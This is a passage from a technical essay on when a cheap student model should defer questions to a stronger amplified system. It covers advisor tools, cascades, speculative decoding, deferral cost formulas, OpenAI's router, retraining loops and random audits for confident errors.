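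Asking for help with sub-questions suits an amplified system, which already splits questions into parts. A student working on 384 × 19 might know 300 × 19 but be unsure of 84 × 19. It could answer the first part itself and have only the second split further, so the tree of calls would grow only where the student was unsure. If the student made a confident mistake in either part, the total would still be wrong.

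### Anthropic's advisor tool

In April 2026, Anthropic released a tool that lets a cheap model, the executor, consult a more expensive one, the advisor, about single steps of a task. The executor runs the task from beginning to end and decides when to consult the advisor. Anthropic's servers then send the advisor the whole conversation so far. The advisor returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, typically in 400 to 700 tokens, and the executor carries on. The advisor uses no tools and writes nothing for the user, so the customer pays the cheap model's rate for most of the output.

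Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%. However, Sonnet used its thinking mode when it worked alone, whereas with an advisor it had thinking turned off and was given a special prompt. Some of the saving may therefore have come from turning thinking off, and the effect of the advice on accuracy is hard to isolate.

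The result for Haiku, a smaller model, is easier to interpret because thinking was off in every run. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Haiku scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with an Opus advisor. Haiku with the advisor cost more than Haiku alone but 85% less per task than Sonnet, which still scored much higher.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, covers newer models, such as Opus 5.5 advising Haiku 5.5. It recommends that the executor consult the advisor early, after looking at the relevant files but before committing to an approach. On difficult tasks, it recommends that the executor consult the advisor again after writing its changes and running the tests. The benefit shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

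Without extra instructions, executors tend to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. Reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult at its second turn raised its pass rate by about 7 points, but the same reminder had no measurable effect on Sonnet and slightly hurt Opus. Asking too early can also lower pass rates. With the reminder, they were 3 to 4 points lower on tasks where the executor would normally have waited until at least the seventh turn. The advisor had less information, and the early call could replace a better-timed one.

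Anthropic also tried telling Haiku to consult a stronger model before its first change to any file, even a one-line edit. Under this rule, Haiku doesn't have to recognise that a task is difficult. A prompt containing a close variant of the rule raised Haiku's pass rate on coding by about 7.5 points but lowered its accuracy on web research by about 4 points.

If the advisor is overloaded or takes too long, the executor gets an error message and continues without advice. That makes sense for a tool meant to save money, but a student that requests advice because its next action may be irreversible should wait for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has no setting that lets developers force a consultation. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* suggests asking for one in the instructions.

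A small trial by an Anthropic employee shows what can go wrong if the executor chooses when to ask for help. In *Cost Optimization on the Claude API*, Lehrburger (2026) had several models process ten claims for a fictional car insurer, twice each. The models had to approve or deny each claim, or send it to a supervisor or the fraud unit.

| | Correct out of 10, in two runs | Average cost per claim |
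|---|---|---|
| **Haiku alone** | 7 and 4 | 1.9 cents |
| **Haiku with Opus advisor** | 9 and 7 | 11.1 cents |
| **Sonnet, low effort** | 9 and 8 | 5.0 cents |
| **Sonnet, low effort, with Opus advisor** | 8 and 8 | 6.3 cents |
| **Sonnet, medium effort** | 10 and 10 | 5.0 cents |

The executors correctly decided the claims they asked about. Their mistakes were on borderline claims that they decided without asking. Lehrburger recommends triggering the consultation with an easily checked outside signal, such as the size of the payout, because recognising a hard case takes judgement that the executor lacks. Ten claims are too few to rank these options reliably, but Haiku with an advisor cost more than twice as much as Sonnet at medium effort, which made no mistakes.

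### Learning when to ask

Researchers at ETH Zurich tested the same arrangement independently, using two of Google's Gemini models instead of Anthropic's tool. Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, trained a separate controller to decide when the cheaper model should consult the stronger one. The controller can step in before each new instruction, when progress stalls and just before the final answer. It ignores the model's stated confidence and looks at only three things:

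1. How far the task has got, in four stages.
2. Whether the latest output shows an error, shows no error or doesn't exist yet.
3. Whether the model has already received advice.

These combine into 24 possible situations. During training, the controller sometimes consults and sometimes doesn't, and records the average result of each choice in each situation. The result of an attempt is

$$G = Y - cN$$

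where *Y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure, *N* is the number of consultations and *c* is a fixed charge for each. On SWE-bench Verified, another set of programming problems, *c* was about 0.03, so one more consultation was worthwhile if it raised the chance of success by more than about 3 percentage points. A separate cap allowed at most four per task.

The researchers compared this with other ways of choosing when to consult. The table gives averages over three runs of 50 programming problems.

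| Who or what decides | Consultations per task | Problems solved | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No advisor** | 0 | 18.0% | $11.48 |
| **The model coordinating the task** | 0.41 | 29.3% | $15.77 |
| **Chance** | 2.53 | 28.0% | $17.33 |
| **Fixed rules based on Anthropic's advice** | 2.75 | 41.3% | $21.50 |
| **Trained controller** | 2.78 | 48.0% | $22.09 |
| **Stronger model does everything** | – | 62.0% | $45.90 |

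The coordinating model asked for help too rarely and too late. It asked less than once every two tasks on average, and 77% of its requests came in the final third of the work, compared with 47% of the controller's. The coordinating model's share was 64% on a benchmark of terminal tasks and 76% on one of customer service. Its few requests still seem to have been useful, since it solved slightly more programming problems than were solved with random timing, which used six times as many consultations.

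When the model consulted at every opportunity, it solved only 34.0% of the problems, presumably because it often used up its four requests early. With a cap of ten requests, it solved about 55%, more than the controller, at a cost of about $28. Developers who can afford more requests may therefore not need to time them so carefully.

The controller learned from tasks similar to those in the test, and training it required knowing which attempts had succeeded. The researchers also left out training problems that neither model could solve. On the more varied terminal tasks, the controller solved no more than the fixed rules did, although it cost slightly less.

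Unlike a full handover, advice also depends on the cheaper model acting on it. In 58% of the programming attempts that still failed with the trained controller, the main problem was that the cheaper model had ignored its advisor. People who checked such cases confirmed that the advice had arrived and was relevant.

Some agents ask for help too often. In *When to ASK*, Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to cross a grid of ice without falling into holes. Before each move, they ran the network 100 times with random parts of it switched off. If the results were too uncertain, a language model received the network's suggested move and chose what to do.

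Asking for help brought almost no improvement on maps of the size used in training. The network consulted a 72-billion-parameter model on 24% to 58% of steps, but this hardly ever changed the move. A network trained on eight-by-eight maps and tested on smaller ones almost never reached the goal by itself. When it could ask for help, it asked at every step. On the smallest maps, it then reached the goal in 95% of attempts with helpers of 32 or 72 billion parameters, but in at most 7% with helpers of 3 to 14 billion. The uncertainty signal did respond to the unfamiliar maps, but asking at every step was much like handing over the whole task.

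### Giving up partway through an answer

A student can also abandon its own answer partway through. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this as a problem of when to stop. As the student writes, a separate estimate of its chance of finishing correctly, *b*, changes with each new token. If the only alternative is to finish the answer, the student should hand over when

$$b < q - c + m$$

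where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right, *c* is the cost of the handover and *m* is the cost of writing the rest of the answer. Both costs are fractions of the harm done by a wrong answer. Suppose *q* is 95%, *c* is 5%, and *m* starts at 4% and falls to zero. The threshold then falls from 94% at the first token to 90% at the last, because handing over late saves less writing.

This simple rule makes the student hand over too readily, because it ignores the option of waiting a few more tokens, which might settle the doubt. Shaikh proves that the best policy still uses a threshold that varies over time. The proof assumes that each token's evidence is independent once it's known whether the answer will be right, but real tokens depend heavily on one another.

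In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model and a 7-billion-parameter one, handing over partway through an answer gave better results for the same cost than waiting until the answer was complete. The estimate also separated successes from failures better as the answer went on. The test kept the threshold constant, so it didn't show whether varying it helps. Shaikh also proves that the extra cost has a limit, which depends on how well calibrated the estimate is, and concludes that improving calibration matters more than a cleverer rule. Confident errors remain the main problem, because the student finishes them without handing over.

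### Deferring single tokens

*RelayLLM* (2026) lets a small model output a command that has a larger model generate the next *n* tokens, after which the small model resumes. This depends on the small model recognizing when it needs help. *MentorCollab* (2026) instead picks token positions at random and checks whether the two models diverge there, so it can find disagreements that the small model wouldn't have flagged.

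Speculative decoding goes further by having the large model check every token. Yaniv Leviathan and two colleagues at Google introduced it in 2022 to make large models faster. The small model drafts several tokens, and the large model computes probabilities for all of them in one parallel pass. That pass usually takes about as long as generating a single token, because much of the time goes to loading the model's weights from memory.

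Suppose the small model gives a drafted token *x* probability *s*(*x*) and the large one gives it *t*(*x*). The system keeps the token with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{t(x)}{s(x)}\right)$$

It therefore always keeps a token that the large model considers at least as likely as the small one does. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token, with probabilities proportional to max(0, *t* − *s*). The table shows the calculation for three possible next tokens.

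| Next token | Small model | Large model | Kept from draft | Added as replacement | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **cat** | 60% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| **dog** | 30% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| **fox** | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

The small model drafts "cat" too often, so the system keeps only two-thirds of those drafts. It replaces the rejected third, which makes up 20% of all cases, with "dog", the only token the small model underrated. The final probabilities then exactly match the large model's.

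This works for any two distributions. A given token is drafted and accepted with probability min(*s*, *t*). Replacement after a rejection adds max(0, *t* − *s*), because the total chance of a rejection equals the total amount by which *s* falls below *t* across all tokens. The two parts always add up to *t*.

Speculative decoding doesn't require the small model to detect its own errors. If the small model assigns a wrong token a probability of 99% and the large model assigns it 1%, the system rejects that token about 99% of the time it is drafted. A poor small model only makes the process slower. If the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each has an independent 80% chance of being accepted, each pass of the large model yields about 3.4 tokens on average. But the large model still has to process every token, so speculative decoding mostly saves time, whereas a student that defers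 only some inputs also saves computation.

Speculative cascades, proposed by Harikrishna Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues in 2024, relax the acceptance rule of speculative decoding. The small model still drafts and the large one still scores the draft in parallel, but a deferral rule decides at each position which model's probabilities to follow. If the small model starts an answer with "12" and the large one would have started with "The answer is 12", speculative decoding would probably reject the first token, although both answers are right. A speculative cascade can keep it if the small model is about as confident as the large one. An ordinary cascade can't compare the two models' probabilities when it decides whether to defer. The drawback of speculative cascades is that the output is no longer guaranteed to match the large model's distribution, and a confident mistake can survive.

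Speculative decoding saves time because a single large model can score a finished draft much faster than it could write one. A distilled student can't save time this way with an amplified system, because by the time the system could check the student's answer, it would already have produced its own. The system also doesn't directly provide a probability for the student's answer, and estimating one would mean running the whole process many times. Developers could use speculative decoding inside each of the amplified system's calls, which would make the system faster but wouldn't determine when the student should ask it for help.

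Some answers are easy to check. Anyone can test a factorisation by multiplying the factors, so a student could attempt every such problem and hand back only those where its answer fails. But iterated amplification is meant for questions like which transit system a city should build, where checking an answer may take almost as much work as finding one.

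## How often a student can defer and stay cheap

Without a cheap way to check answers, every deferral means a full run of the stronger system, so the cost of the arrangement depends mostly on how often the student defers. If a call to the student costs *s*, a run of the teacher costs *t*, and the student defers a share *r* of its inputs, the average cost per input is

$$C = s + r\,t$$

The student's cost counts in full because the student attempts every input first. The table gives the average cost in student calls.

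| Deferral rate | Teacher costs 10 calls | Teacher costs 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1%** | 1.01 | 2 |
| **1%** | 1.1 | 11 |
| **10%** | 2 | 101 |
| **50%** | 6 | 501 |
| **90%** | 10 | 901 |

Deferral is cheaper than sending everything to the teacher as long as the deferral rate *r* is below 1 − *s*/*t*, where *s* and *t* are the costs of running the student and the teacher on one input. The break-even rate is 90% for a teacher that costs 10 times as much as the student and 99.9% for one that costs 1,000 times as much, and almost any cascade defers less often than that. Staying close to the student's own cost is much harder, because the total is twice the student's cost at a deferral rate of 10% with the first teacher and 0.1% with the second.

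With the more expensive teacher, the student's price has little effect on the total cost. Suppose a student defers 10% of its inputs, and its developers consider sampling ten answers per input to measure its confidence better. That would raise the student's cost per input from 1 to 10, but it would still save money if it brought the deferral rate below 9.1% with no loss of accuracy.

### When sub-questions can be deferred too

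An amplified system doesn't have a fixed price, because it is built from calls to the student, and the student may defer those as well. Suppose the system splits each deferred question into *n* sub-questions, and the student defers every question, at any level, with the same probability *r*. Let *N* be the average number of calls that one question sets off. There is always one call. With probability *r* there are also *n* sub-questions, each of which sets off *N* calls of its own:

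$$N = 1 + r\,n\,N \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = \frac{1}{1-nr}$$

This holds only while *nr* is below 1. With ten sub-questions per split, the averages are:

| Deferral rate | Average calls per question |
|---|---|
| **2%** | 1.25 |
| **5%** | 2 |
| **8%** | 5 |
| **9%** | 10 |
| **9.9%** | 100 |
| **10%** | no limit |

At 10%, each level of the tree contains as many calls, on average, as the level above it, so the average total grows without bound as levels are added. Extra calls for splitting a question and combining the answers would raise the totals slightly but would not change the 10% limit.

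The number of calls per question varies widely around the average. At a deferral rate of 9%, the student answers 91% of questions in a single call, and the other 9% take 101 calls on average. Small changes in the deferral rate also have a large effect on the bill, which goes up fivefold if unfamiliar inputs push the rate from 5% to 9%.

A cap on depth keeps the total number of calls finite. If the student defers 20% of questions, each deferred question splits into ten, and splitting stops after five levels, the average is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32, or 63 calls. Splitting every question down to the bottom level would take 111,111. But the student has to answer all 32 or so questions at the bottom level, including about six that it would otherwise defer, and the answers above them then rely on those doubtful answers.

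This is an illustration, not a forecast, and its least realistic assumption is that *r* is the same everywhere. Sub-questions should be easier than the questions they come from, since splitting would otherwise have little point. If the deferral rate starts at 20% and halves at each level, the average is only about 6.3 calls, even without a cap.

Other departures from the formula's assumptions increase the number of calls. Suppose the student defers 1% of questions on half of its topics and 9% on the other half, and that sub-questions stay on the same topic. The overall rate is 5%, for which the formula gives 2 calls, but the true average is about 5.6 because the difficult topics account for most of the calls. Sub-questions may also be worded unlike anything in the student's training data. To predict the cost, developers therefore need to measure deferral separately for different topics, and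 on sub-questions as well as users' questions.

### Competing with less careful systems

Christiano wants safe AI systems to be about as cheap and capable as the best systems anyone could build without regard for safety. He worries that developers who spend heavily on safety will fall behind, and that those who accept the most risk will build the most efficient systems. Preventing this would take coordination between countries as well as companies. By his strict standard, a safety method succeeds only if its share of total costs shrinks towards zero as AI gets more powerful.

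The extra cost of making AI safe is often called the alignment tax. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* credits Christiano with distinguishing between finding ways to pay this tax and reducing it. A student that defers less often without making more mistakes reduces the tax.

In *AI control on the cheap*, an undated essay archived on Arbital, Christiano argues that expensive oversight needn't make a finished system expensive to run. A person with AI assistants might spend several hours evaluating a decision that an agent made in a minute. This evaluation is only used to produce training data, and once trained, the agent acts immediately.

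Even during training, the overseer can be consulted rarely. The agent gets a cheap automatic reward *R* in every trial. In a small share ε of trials, chosen at random, the overseer also gives a score *A*, and the agent gets an additional reward of

$$\frac{A-R}{\varepsilon}$$

The total averages exactly *A* over trials. If *R* is 0.9, *A* is 0.4 and ε is 1%, the agent loses 50 points in one trial out of 100, which lowers its average reward by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4. The reward gets noisier as ε gets smaller, so this works best when *R* is already a good guide to what the overseer would think.

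In training, only a few trials need to be checked, because only the average across trials matters. But in use, running the amplified system on one question doesn't correct the student's answer to another, so each deferred question needs its own run. Deferral therefore brings back some of the computation that Christiano hoped to confine to training.

How much of this would be tolerable? Christiano suspects that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than the alternative, or perhaps even twice as much. If the unsafe alternative costs the same as the student alone, the highest deferral rates that fit these budgets are:

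| Budget | Teacher costs 10 calls | Teacher costs 1,000 calls | Ten sub-questions, each of which may be deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% more** | 1% | 0.01% | 0.9% |
| **Twice as much** | 10% | 0.1% | 5% |

Measured deferral rates are mostly higher than this. The lowest rate in Burleigh's cascades for marking maths explanations was 7%. That would fit the larger budget if a teacher call costs as much as 10 student calls, but if it costs as much as 1,000, the system would be 71 times as expensive as the student alone.

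The comparison may be too harsh, though, since the unsafe alternative could also use a lot of compute for each answer. If it uses as much as ten student calls, a system with twice the compute can use 20. The student could then defer 1.9% of its inputs to the teacher that uses as much compute as 1,000 student calls, or 9.5% in the case with ten sub-questions.

Comparisons should also include accuracy, because a higher deferral rate usually improves it somewhat. One commenter on *Three kinds of competitiveness* prefers a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because developers can usually trade performance against cost. According to another comment there, the best implementation of iterated amplification at the time would have been neither competitive nor aligned at scale.

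A percentage limit on deferrals makes less sense when errors are serious. Suppose a student call costs a hundredth of a cent and the amplified system makes 1,000 such calls per input. Deferring 1% of inputs makes the service 11 times as expensive as the student alone, but each deferred input costs only 10 cents. With the error rates from the earlier child's dose example, deferring is worth that cost whenever a mistake would do more than about $111 of harm.

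A hospital would presumably pay that. The incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, since a company that skips the check can charge less and may never pay for the mistake. Here Christiano's worry about competition still applies, and some rule or agreement would have to make every company pay for the check.

Christiano thinks researchers should aim for no overhead, even if they don't strictly need to achieve it, because many designs that seem only slightly inefficient will turn out to be completely impractical. Recursive deferral fits this description well. A student that defers 9% of its questions may seem only a little worse than one that defers 5%, but it can require far more calls in total.

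### When more deferral lowers accuracy

Deferring more often doesn't always improve accuracy. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built cascades from cheap classifiers that check text for five kinds of error. The first classifier passed its least confident cases to the next stage, and the researchers tried deferral rates from 0% to 50% at each of two handovers. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on texts with the error and on texts without it.

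For three kinds of error, accuracy peaked when the first classifier deferred 20–30% of its cases, and fell when it deferred more. These cascades beat their best single member by 1.9 to 3.3 points. They matched or exceeded GPT-6 Sol, a large general-purpose model, at 1.2–3.3% of its cost and in about a fifth of the time. For contradictions within a text, the best cascade deferred no cases.

Liu and colleagues put the strongest classifier first, so it deferred to weaker ones. Unsurprisingly, the weaker classifiers stopped helping once the deferred cases were ones the first could handle. A distilled student, by contrast, normally defers to a system that is better on average, so its accuracy might peak much later or keep rising as it defers more cases.

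An amplified system can be worse than its student on easy questions. Suppose the student gets a certain kind of sum right 99% of the time. If the amplified system splits the sum into ten parts and has an independent 99.5% chance of getting each part right, it gets all ten right only about 95% of the time. Deferring these sums would use more compute and produce about five times as many errors. Developers should therefore look for the deferral rate with the best accuracy before asking how much deferral their budget allows.

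### Queues and delay

The stronger system may also be unable to keep up, whatever the budget. Suppose it includes a person who spends five minutes on each question. That person can handle 96 questions in an eight-hour day, so a student that gets a million questions a day can defer about one in 10,000.

Saketos and colleagues, whose model learns when to defer as its experts' queue grows and shrinks, assumed more expert capacity in their main experiments. One question arrived each round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one in that round, so the long-run deferral rate couldn't exceed 35%. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a handover, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question.

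Suppose the last question of the day arrives when *b* others are waiting. From the researchers' formula for the cost of clearing a queue, one can work out that the model should defer if its chance of being right is below

$$1 - 0.25 - \frac{0.03\,(b+0.65)}{0.35}$$

The deferral threshold is 69% with an empty queue, 35% with four questions waiting and 9% with seven. The queue holds at most eight questions, and when it is full the model has to answer everything itself. If more questions are still to come, the threshold for an empty queue can be lower than 69%, but never higher. Slower experts lower it further.

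Tracking the queue gave the researchers' method no advantage when the experts could answer each deferred question before the next one arrived. When the experts were slower than that, the method generally did much better than methods that ignored the queue.

This policy minimises average cost, but the learner gives more answers it is unsure of when the system is busiest. That could be dangerous if a crisis produces many unusual questions. The learner in this setup also doesn't control the order in which experts take questions. A system that handles serious questions would probably need to move them ahead in the queue or reserve some of the experts' time for them.

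When an amplified system is made only of model calls, developers can shorten the wait by running sub-questions in parallel, as long as the sub-questions don't depend on one another's answers. With enough hardware, a tree of 111,111 calls over five levels might take only about as long as eleven calls in a row, six on the way down and five to combine the answers. Running the calls in parallel doesn't reduce their total cost.

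### What happened to OpenAI's router

OpenAI has probably run the largest public trial of automatic handover. Fortune (2025) reported that when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, ChatGPT used a hidden router to switch to deeper reasoning for questions that seemed to need it. Users no longer had to know which model suited which question.

The router increased the use of reasoning models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said shortly after the launch that the share of free users using them had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%.

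These figures count anyone who used the reasoning model, even someone who had only one of twenty questions routed to it, so they aren't deferral rates. OpenAI also didn't say how much more a reasoning answer cost. If the figures were shares of questions, and a reasoning answer cost ten times as much as a fast one, the average cost per answer would have risen by about half for free users and nearly doubled for Plus subscribers.

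After four months, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and from subscribers to Go, its cheapest subscription. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes the note of 11 December 2025 in which the company ended automatic switching to reasoning on those plans. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder reports that, according to a source familiar with the decision, reasoning could take minutes and had hurt the number of people using ChatGPT each day. OpenAI had also added a button that let people skip the rest of the reasoning and get an answer at once.

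OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company shortened GPT-5.2's standard thinking time after observing that paying customers also preferred faster responses.

Automatic switching lasted longer on other plans. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described a "single auto-switching system". According to AI Toolbox, the Instant setting on the Plus and Pro plans stopped switching to a thinking level by itself on 14 September 2026.

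People now mostly choose for themselves how much the model should think, using a slider described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, updated in late October 2026. Business customers can still turn on a setting that adds thinking automatically, but Plus and Pro subscribers can't use it on the web. OpenAI has also tried to make the wait less noticeable. Since October, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. That seems fine for a restaurant recommendation, but less so for a medical dose, where someone might act on the first version of the answer.

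The reported reasons for withdrawing the router were delay, cost and users' preferences. OpenAI hasn't published how often the router sent questions to the right model, so none of this shows that it chose badly. The withdrawal does suggest that a deferral rate can be too high for users even when deferring improves the answers, because most users notice a two-minute wait but can't easily tell that an answer has improved.

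For a time, the router also deferred when the stakes were high, sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle these conversations just as well, and began sending them to that model so that people in distress would get help sooner.

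## Using handed-back inputs to train the next student

OpenAI ended one kind of handover by training its fast model to do the slower model's job. A deferring student can improve in the same way, because every handover leaves behind an input the student was unsure about and a stronger system's answer to it. The loop works like this:

1. The student answers the inputs it is confident about and defers the rest.
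2. The amplified system answers the deferred inputs.
3. Developers add each deferred input and its answer to the training data.
4. They train a new student on the enlarged data. If it learns from the answers, it defers fewer inputs of the same kind.

If the deferral rate falls from 10% to 5%, the amplified system handles half as many inputs and produces half as many new training examples, so progress tends to slow as the student improves.

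Choosing training examples this way is a form of active learning. An early version used a committee of models and requested labels for the inputs on which they disagreed. Christiano's essay *Efficient feedback* recommends active learning for getting the most out of expensive human feedback, by concentrating on the cases most likely to be informative. Ordinary active learning only has to improve the model, but a deferral also has to give someone a good answer, so a strange question that will never come up again may be well worth deferring even though the student learns little from it.

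### Training on the inputs a student actually meets

Errors in imitation do more damage in tasks with many steps. A model trained to steer on an expert's laps has no training examples from the edge of the track, so once it drifts there, it may keep making mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator that errs with probability ε on the expert's inputs can make as many as *T*²ε mistakes over *T* steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes.

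DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) lets the learner act, then has the expert label each point the learner reached with what the expert would have done there. It adds these labels to all the earlier training data, trains a new learner on the whole collection, and repeats the process. A learner with a 0.1% error rate on the inputs it reaches by itself makes only 0.1 mistakes per 100 steps, on average.

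Like DAgger, a deferral loop trains the student on inputs from its own work. But DAgger's expert labels every input the learner reaches, including those it handles with high confidence, while in a deferral loop the stronger system labels only the inputs the student hands back.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to programming agents with a 30-billion-parameter teacher. At each turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, and the teacher acted less often as training went on. The teacher labeled every turn, including those where the student acted. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way solved 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 26.2% for the next-best training method.

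Running the teacher at every turn may be practical in training, but a student in use would save no computation if its amplified system still had to answer every input. DAgger also assumes that the teacher is always right. *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) disputes this assumption for language-model agents, whose actions often can't be judged until much later, and proposes a method that filters out the teacher's errors.

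### Systems that learn from their handovers

In *Cache & Distil* (2023), Ramírez, Lindemann and colleagues built an early language-model version of the loop. The student was T5-base, a small model, and the teacher was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. After every 1,000 requests, they reset the student to its original weights and trained it on all the teacher's answers so far. They compared several rules for choosing which requests to send to the teacher, giving each rule the same number of teacher calls. The table shows averages over four classification tasks and a range of budgets.

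| When the system calls the teacher | System's accuracy | Final student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| **For every request until the budget runs out** | 74.5% | 70.2% |
| **When the student's top two answers are close** | 75.7% | 70.1% |
| **When earlier versions of the student disagree** | 75.5% | 70.6% |

Deferring uncertain requests gave users slightly better answers but didn't produce a clearly better student. The requests came in random order, so a student trained on the earliest ones effectively had a random sample. Hard questions were apparently no better for training than ordinary ones.

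Ramírez and colleagues suspected that the teacher's mistakes on hard questions were holding the student back. To test this, they removed every wrong teacher answer from the training data. The final students improved by about 2 points under each of the three rules, so the teacher's mistakes don't explain the result.

Nie, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Online Cascade Learning for Efficient Inference over Streams*, trained the deferral rule along with the students. Their cascade started with logistic regression, a simple classifier, followed by a language model with 110 million parameters and then GPT-3.5. At first, GPT-3.5 answered every input. The smaller models trained on its answers, and a small network attached to each of them learned to predict when that model would disagree with GPT-3.5.

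On film reviews, GPT-3.5 handled all of the first 160 inputs, but only about 30% of inputs by the time nearly 4,000 had arrived. On a hate-speech task, the system called GPT-3.5 for fewer than 10% of inputs and reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 83.3% for GPT-3.5 alone. The saving was only about 20% on a fact-checking task, because the small models lacked the necessary knowledge.

*TRACER* (Rida, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher and simple text classifiers as students. After each batch of inputs, the system retrains the classifiers, sets a new threshold and deploys the new version only if it agrees with Sonnet often enough on held-out inputs. On bank customers' questions, with a target of 95% agreement, the share deferred to Sonnet fell from 26.6% after the first batch to 17.4% after the fifth. However, the test added every input to the training data, including those the student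 would have kept. A live system would have had Sonnet's answers only for the inputs it deferred.

A weak model can also learn from its handovers without retraining. *From Deferral to Learning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents Inter-Cascade, a system in which the strong model answers each deferred question and writes a general strategy for solving similar ones. The system stores the question, answer and strategy together. When a new question arrives, it adds the two most similar stored questions, with their answers and strategies, to the weak model's prompt.

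The researchers used GPT-3.5 as the weak model and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the strong one, and compared Inter-Cascade with Jung and colleagues' ordinary cascade, which stores nothing. Each pair of figures in the table lists the ordinary cascade first, then Inter-Cascade. The last column is derived from the researchers' other figures.

| | Questions deferred | System's accuracy | Wrong answers the weak model kept, as a share of all questions |
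|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Symbolic (maths)** | 59% → 31% | 66.0% → 70.4% | 30% → 28% |
| **GSM-Plus (maths)** | 46% → 32% | 52.8% → 58.3% | 36% → 34% |
| **MetaMath (maths)** | 49% → 24% | 65.2% → 71.6% | 22% → 22% |
| **NASA history** | 27% → 23% | 71.9% → 72.6% | 18% → 19% |

The maths benchmarks contain many variants of the same problems, which makes stored strategies unusually useful. Deferral fell by only 4 points on the history questions, which have no such variants. The strategies also mattered, because when the prompt included only similar questions and their answers, the weak model deferred 65% of the GSM-Symbolic questions, more than in the ordinary cascade.

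Inter-Cascade made far fewer calls to the strong model on the maths questions and was more accurate overall. But the weak model still gave about as many confident wrong answers as before.

### Errors that never reach the teacher

A deferral loop collects the stronger system's answers only for inputs on which the student has low confidence. When the student is confident but wrong, it answers the input itself, so the next student's training data includes no correction for that error.

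Suppose a student receives 1,000,000 inputs and defers 10% of them. If it gets 0.5% of the other 900,000 wrong, it makes 4,500 confident errors, none of which leads to a correction in the training data. Retraining may still fix some of them, because what the student learns from deferred inputs can carry over to similar ones. But a mistake on a kind of input that the student never defers could persist through any number of rounds of retraining, in both the student's answers and the amplified system's.

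The remedy is to audit a random sample of the inputs the student would have kept by sending them to the amplified system. Auditing 1% of them takes 9,000 extra runs, finds about 45 errors and raises the deferral rate from 10% to 10.9%. Correcting 45 of the 4,500 errors does little good by itself, but developers can also infer from the sample that the error rate on kept inputs is probably between 0.35% and 0.65%, and they can look for what the 45 errors have in common.

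Rare mistakes are harder to find. A mistake that affects 100 of the 900,000 inputs has a 63% chance of appearing in the audit at least once, and one that affects ten inputs has only a 10% chance. If such a mistake could be disastrous, a random audit cannot replace always deferring that kind of input.

An audit also misses any error that the amplified system shares with its student. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, other models shared most of Jev's confident errors. If an amplified system repeated 80% of its student's confident errors, the audit would find nine errors instead of 45, and the error rate would appear to be 0.1%. Some audited inputs therefore need an answer from an independent source, such as a person. People take longer to answer, and Saketos and colleagues point out that questions asked only to gather information join the same queue as ordinary handovers.

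Christiano proposed an early form of this audit, which keeps a human "in the counterfactual loop". Whenever a system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a weighted coin that might land heads once in 100,000 times. If the coin lands heads, the system consults the person, who can take as long as necessary. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if consulted, and acts on the prediction. Because it can't predict the coin, the judgements it learns from are a fair sample of all its cases, including those where it has high confidence.

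One person could oversee thousands of machines this way by carefully reviewing a few decisions a day. But if only one in 100,000 decisions is audited, a student that keeps 900,000 inputs would get just nine audits, with about a 4% chance of finding any of its 4,500 errors. Christiano expected such rare consultation to work for an AI that could predict people's judgements mostly from other evidence, and thought weaker systems might have to consult people regularly. The scheme also doesn't include deferral, so cases that are hard for the system are no more likely than others to reach the person. Combining deferral with random audits would give a student both protections.

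Nie and colleagues' cascade already includes something like an audit. It sends randomly chosen inputs straight to GPT-3.5, however confident the smaller models are. The researchers added this to speed up learning, and its probability shrinks over time. The algorithm in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* also explores at random, at a rate that falls to 10% after 1,000 inputs and 1% after a million.

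A falling audit rate makes sense if the inputs stay much the same. But if a new kind of input appears later, there will be few audits to catch confident errors on it. Nie and colleagues tested a mild shift by holding back all reviews of comedies until the last third of the stream, and average accuracy hardly changed. Developers who expect larger shifts should probably keep the audit rate above a fixed minimum.

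### Correcting for a biased sample

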